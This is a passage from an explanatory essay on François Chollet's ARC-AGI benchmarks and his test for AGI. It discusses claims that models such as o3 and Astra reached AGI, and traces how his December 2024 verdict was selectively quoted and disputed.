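In a statement quoted in the Hacker News discussion, Chollet recalled predicting at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a leading model would saturate it in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it. Six months after the launch, he conceded that progress had come "about 2x faster than I anticipated". That is true of the adapter scores, but the best score in the standard harness was 81.2% in December, nearly nine months after the launch. By that measure, his original forecast could still turn out to be about right.

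Others were ready to announce AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that it was not unreasonable to believe the AGI era had begun, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads this as a claim about how people will look back on the period, not as a claim that Astra had passed an OpenAI test for AGI. On 6 September, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

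Marcus (2026) took the model seriously in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated that Astra builds them. But he thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Intenex made the most direct argument that AGI had arrived. The benchmark's makers had repeatedly made it harder, and Intenex argued that if a model and its harness could still get a near-perfect score on the best-known measure of progress towards AGI, the combination must effectively be AGI. Chollet had already rejected that inference in December 2024. His test requires that nobody can create any more tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and a perfect score only shows that AI can solve one set of them.

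### Who has to fail, and for how long?

Chollet didn't say who has to find it impossible to write such tasks, or how long they have to try. One researcher giving up after a week would prove very little, but if everyone has to fail forever, no model can ever pass the test.

How long each benchmark lasted is a rough substitute. The first lasted about five years, from 2019 until o3. ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025, and models were scoring above 90% within about a year and a half. ARC-AGI-3 lasted just over five months if the adapter counts. Tasks that are easy for people evidently now stay hard for AI for less time. However, developers now know in advance that an ARC-AGI benchmark will matter to their reputation, so these times may be a poorer guide to tasks that nobody has publicised.

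Even if models solve a benchmark quickly, that also doesn't mean such tasks are impossible to create. If people could write a new benchmark every spring that no model could solve until autumn, Chollet's condition would still be unmet.

Chollet's test also leaves some doubt about whether a single system must solve all the tasks, because he wrote of tasks that are hard for "AI" rather than for one particular system. A loose reading would allow a different specialised program for each kind of task, even if none of them had general intelligence. The contest-winning programs of 2026 could then count towards AGI even if they could do nothing else. It makes more sense to require one system to handle all the tasks, and Astra comes much closer to that than a contest entry does. OpenAI lists it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, in addition to its scores on the two later benchmarks.

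### Which tasks and which tools count?

Folding laundry is easy for most people but hard for a model without hands. If Chollet's test includes physical tasks like this, it is partly a test of robots, and poor hardware could delay AGI. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant asked whether a system as good as Einstein but unable to fold clothes could be AGI, and another replied that Stephen Hawking wasn't very good at folding clothes either. That reply is fair, since few people would judge a person's intelligence by physical ability. ARC Prize's own benchmarks avoid the problem by using tasks that both people and models can do on a screen.

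Leaving out physical tasks makes the choice of harness more important, because a model can then act only through software. ARC Prize argues that its standard harness treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. But human players remember why they made their last move. If a model loses its reasoning between moves, its failure is weak evidence that the games are hard for AI.

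Allowing any harness would go too far the other way. ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to write and run code, and Astra built a small set of tools for each game, including one program to find a way through the maze and another to predict the patrols. The human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. A harness could also contain solutions its developers had worked out for these games.

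The provider adapter falls between these extremes. It uses settings that any developer can switch on, and OpenAI says they were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder quotes Chollet as accepting different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". On that basis the adapter scores should count, and the ARC-AGI-3 games have not been an example of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI since September 2026.

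### Can anyone show that it is impossible?

The main strength of Chollet's test is that one impressive score isn't enough to pass it, because a single counterexample outweighs any number of solved tasks. But the test is useless for dating the arrival of AGI, since the most anyone could ever report is that they haven't found a counterexample yet.

A usable version of Chollet's test would have to limit the search for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. Several independent teams might each get a year with the same fixed model, and have to show that their tasks were easy for a random sample of adults. If none of the teams found such a task, that would be strong evidence that the model had met the test. ARC Prize has done something like this with its benchmarks, but it is a single organisation and has not set a point at which it would conclude that the search had failed.

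Some differences between people and AI still show up outside ARC-AGI, though they are getting smaller. The research group Epoch AI has models play the same board game ten times to see whether they improve. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first to improve substantially with practice. People still improve slightly more.

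### A more demanding definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This covers much more than Chollet's test, which involves only tasks that people find easy, because people can also learn hard skills such as surgery or Mandarin. A system that met the definition should also pass the test, since it would learn easy tasks as well as people do. But a model might pass the test without meeting the definition if it had seen so much in training that no easy task was new to it, yet still learned difficult skills much more slowly than people.

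*ARC Prize 2025* gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. It argues that the reasoning of the leading models at the time was still limited by what their knowledge covered. Astra's results on games with no instructions weaken this argument but don't refute it, because the number of actions measures only a model's experience inside the game. The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out what the model learned in training, which Chollet's 2019 formula counts among the priors.

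Whether a system meets ARC Prize's definition of AGI also depends on how efficiency is measured, which the definition doesn't specify. Astra needs fewer actions than people, but much more money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the $18,817 cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts. ARC Prize also calculated that running a human brain on mains electricity would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

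### ARC-AGI-4 and invention

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will measure the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. The choice fits what happened in 2026, when AI solved famous open problems in mathematics. Faisal reports that the organisers pointed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, as a sign that AI can work through a problem exhaustively once someone has stated it formally. AI may be less able to come up with the problem or a new concept.

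It is unclear whether ordinary people can do that either. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 were useful for Chollet's test because ARC Prize had members of the public solve the tasks first. A test of small-scale invention could work the same way, since most people can make up a game for a child or find a new use for a broken umbrella. But if ARC-AGI-4 demands the originality of a good scientist, most people will fail it too. A low AI score would then be a reason to doubt that AI can invent, but the tasks would not be easy for people and hard for AI.

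## How the lines were quoted, shortened and disputed

Writers who quoted one part of Chollet's verdict often left out the others, so people who heard about it second-hand got different versions. His "step-function" praise is near the top of his post, while his denial that o3 is AGI and his test for AGI come much further down.

### The first day

At 7:12 pm on 20 December 2024, Willison quoted the opening of the post on his own blog without comment, crediting Chollet. The quotation contains the two scores, the "step-function" sentence and the advice that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. The wording is accurate, but someone who read only this would learn that the benchmark's creator found the result surprising and important, but not whether he thought o3 was AGI.

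Three hours later Willison linked to the whole post, which he called the most insightful coverage of o3 he had seen. This time he quoted the denial and the forecast for ARC-AGI-2 but not the "step-function" sentence. He also left out the last two sentences of Chollet's paragraph, which contain the AGI test. Chollet still doesn't come across as dismissive, because Willison included a passage on how o3 "overcomes" earlier models' trouble with novelty.

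Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, published in Fortune that afternoon, took Chollet's denial from X rather than the blog. In her words, he answered the AGI question with "an unequivocal no", which is firmer than the blog's "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". Chollet was a little warmer on X about what o3 meant for AGI, calling it "very impressive" and "a big milestone on the way towards AGI", while the blog does not describe it as a milestone on the way to AGI. He was also a little blunter about its failures, saying there were still a "fair number" of simple tasks it could not solve, where the blog has "some very easy tasks".

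Goldman credited the "step-function" line to ARC Prize, and Willison credited it to Chollet. Either attribution is defensible, because the line appeared on ARC Prize's website in a post that switches between "we" and "I". Greg Brockman of OpenAI used nearly the same phrase when he announced o3, describing "a step function improvement on our most challenging benchmarks", as quoted in *o3 oh my*, a roundup by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Chollet's claim was broader, because it covered AI capabilities in general.

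The roundup also reproduces ARC Prize's announcement on X, which keeps the phrase "genuine breakthrough". In it, ARC Prize asks "Is it AGI?" but answers only that o3 still fails on some very easy tasks. The announcement omits Chollet's plain statement that he didn't think o3 was AGI, so readers had to infer his view.

### Partial and altered quotations

McKay, in *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark*, reproduced the AGI test word for word, along with the forecast before it, but without quotation marks. Chollet's name appears only in the previous paragraph, so the test reads as McKay's own conclusion. Chollet's denial that o3 is AGI also changed in the article's summary, where researchers emphasise that AGI "remains a distant goal" because many simple tasks are unsolved. Chollet had written only that o3 was not AGI "yet" and that "some" tasks were unsolved, without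 saying how far away AGI was.

In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, Gary Marcus cited Chollet's statement that the test was not an acid test for AGI, but left out his praise for o3. Marcus reported the view of Brenden Lake, a professor at New York University, that the test should never have been called ARC-AGI, and wrote that "even Chollet acknowledged this". Chollet's statement said nothing about the name. Marcus also omitted the words that followed it, "as we've repeated dozens of times this year", so a repeated warning looks like an admission forced by o3's score.

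| Use in December 2024 | Praise | Denial | AGI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | "Step-function" line, credited to ARC Prize | Taken from Chollet's post on X | Left out |
| ARC Prize on X | "Genuine breakthrough" | Only implied | Left out |
| Willison, 7:12 pm | "Step-function" line in full | Left out | Left out |
| Willison, 10:17 pm | "Step-function" line left out | Quoted | Left out |
| McKay | In McKay's own words | "Distant goal", credited to researchers | Word for word, uncredited |
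| Marcus | Left out | "Not an acid test", without the rest of the sentence | Left out |

These six examples show that a quotation could be accurate and still leave out half of what Chollet meant. Melanie Mitchell kept both halves in a short piece the next day, quoting his lines on the breakthrough and the acid test. The examples can't show which version most people saw.

Chollet limited his "step-function" sentence to OpenAI's own models, writing that this ability to adapt had never been seen before "in the GPT-family models", and he compared o3 with GPT-4o, which scored 5%. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, a repost of a VentureBeat article, quotes the sentence with its limit and also gives the best earlier score by any method, which was 53%. The researcher Jeremy Berman had reached that score by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with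 a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising solutions. o3's low-compute score was about 23 points higher than Berman's, compared with about 71 points higher than GPT-4o's. Marcus complained that the graph in Chollet's post left out results of this kind, including one from an MIT laboratory, and so made the advance look bigger than it was. His criticism of the graph is fair, though Chollet's sentence is accurate.

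Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI-2 could "potentially" reduce o3's score to under 30%. A user on X, quoted in *o3 oh my*, misreported this forecast as a result, writing that o3 "scores 30% on ARC AGI 2" and had therefore not improved at fluid reasoning at all. ARC-AGI-2 had not been released, and Chollet had reported no score on it.

Some writers could make o3 sound close to AGI without quoting anyone. Bennett and Perrier's *An AI system has reached human level on a test* opened with the news that o3 had achieved human-level results on a test "designed to measure 'general intelligence'". It gave o3's score as 85%, which was actually the threshold for the grand prize. The benchmark's name and a comparison with the average person were enough to give the impression of near-AGI, although the article mentioned that scepticism remained.

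### The AGI test in other people's words

In a 2025 online discussion of one of Chollet's talks, an admirer took his view to be that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise another benchmark on which people and AI differ. This paraphrase leaves out Chollet's requirement that the tasks be easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Taken literally, it would mean that an AI could never qualify as long as it was much better than people at anything, such as long multiplication with a calculator.

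Another participant in the same discussion inferred from the benchmark's name that a high enough score was "a threshold to claim AGI". Others objected that solving ARC was at most necessary for AGI, not sufficient. Intenex's argument from Astra's near-perfect score in September 2026 also treated a high enough score as grounds to claim AGI. Neither Intenex nor the earlier participant was quoting Chollet, but both replaced his rule about every task that people might write with a rule about one benchmark's score.

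ARC Prize also shortened the test. By April 2025, it was describing its benchmarks as highlighting the gap between "what's easy for humans and hard for AI", without the word "regular" that Chollet had put before "humans". The omission matters because ARC Prize needed only two people to solve a task before including it in ARC-AGI-2, and such a task may not be easy for regular humans. The word "gap" also suggests that AGI can be measured by degrees, whereas Chollet's original test gives only a yes or a no.

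### Did Chollet move the goalposts?

Some critics believe Chollet started denying that ARC-AGI tests for AGI only because o3 had beaten it. One wrote in the 2025 discussion that the benchmark "was literally called ARC-AGI" and that its makers began backtracking once OpenAI had cracked it. Another compared this with how people once thought winning at chess would take general intelligence, then said the same of Go, and picked a harder game after each defeat.

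The critics' case rests on more than the name. The organisers had offered a large prize for reaching 85%, which an outsider could easily take as the threshold for AGI. In the same post as the denial, ARC Prize described its mission as being "a North Star towards AGI" and promised more "enduring AGI benchmarks". Chollet's 2019 paper had argued that ARC allowed "fair general intelligence comparisons between AI systems and humans". People who had heard all this understandably expected a human-level score to settle the question.

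Critics have also used a line that isn't Chollet's. In a separate forum debate in 2025, a participant accused him of shifting the goalposts and quoted the June 2024 announcement of the prize. According to that announcement, a solution would "at a minimum" open up a new programming paradigm in which programs "perfectly and reliably generalize", and it would be "on the critical path towards AGI". Another participant pointed out that these were Mike Knoop's words. The mistake is understandable, because Knoop used "we" and was writing about a competition that he and Chollet had launched together, but the promise of perfect generalisation shouldn't be held against Chollet. Knoop also said only that a solution would be on the way to AGI, which is compatible with his refusal to call Astra AGI in 2026.

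The charge is wrong on its main point, because Chollet gave the warning before anyone outside OpenAI and ARC Prize knew o3's score. In November 2024, after announcing that he was leaving Google, he answered questions from programmers online. When one asked what it would mean if a system reached the ARC target, Chollet replied that solving ARC and creating AGI were different things, and that the first model to solve it would "likely not itself be AGI", since it might be specialised in the format of the puzzles. *o3 oh my* quotes a post by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who wrote that Chollet and Knoop "were always very clear" that beating the benchmark wouldn't imply AGI, but that some people had assumed it anyway.

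ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, so it was not a reaction to o3 either. In the November exchange, Chollet said it would resist brute force better while staying about as difficult for people. The human results roughly support this: average scores on the two benchmarks were similar, though the groups and the scoring differed. In the chess analogy, each new game was harder for people as well as for machines, or at least no easier. ARC Prize, by contrast, made its new puzzles much harder for AI without making them noticeably harder for the average person.

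The critics have a better argument about how much Chollet thought passing ARC would mean. In June 2024 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that ARC was "a kind of IQ test for machine intelligence". In November he wrote that the first system to solve it should teach researchers something fundamental about general intelligence, and that its architecture could probably be adapted into a genuine AGI "after a few iterations". He was much more restrained on 6 January 2025, less than three weeks after o3's result. In a statement reproduced by Willison, he called ARC-AGI-1 the most basic possible test of fluid intelligence. He wrote that passing it showed that a system had some fluid intelligence, but revealed "rather little about how intelligent your system is".

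Chollet had a point about simplicity, which he had already made in the June interview when he said that the puzzles required only knowledge that any four- or five-year-old has. The 2019 paper also described ARC as a work in progress with important weaknesses, which critics who quote its abstract tend to leave out. But an IQ test is supposed to show how intelligent the test-taker is, and by January Chollet was saying that ARC-AGI-1 hardly did. He played down what passing meant for any system, though he could have argued instead that o3 was not the solution he had in mind in November, because it exceeded the competition's computing limits to get its best score.

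Chollet's test for AGI appears in the same post as o3's scores, and in none of these earlier remarks. If he had not proposed it before, he told readers how they would recognise AGI only after a system had passed the 85% mark. That doesn't make it a bad test, but it helps explain why some people felt the standard had changed.

In another forum exchange, in May 2025, a participant accepted all of Chollet's caveats but still thought that critics of AI had lost an argument. Before o3, the participant said, people could dispute whether models of this kind had any fluid intelligence. Now even Chollet agreed that they had some, and the open question was how quickly it would grow.
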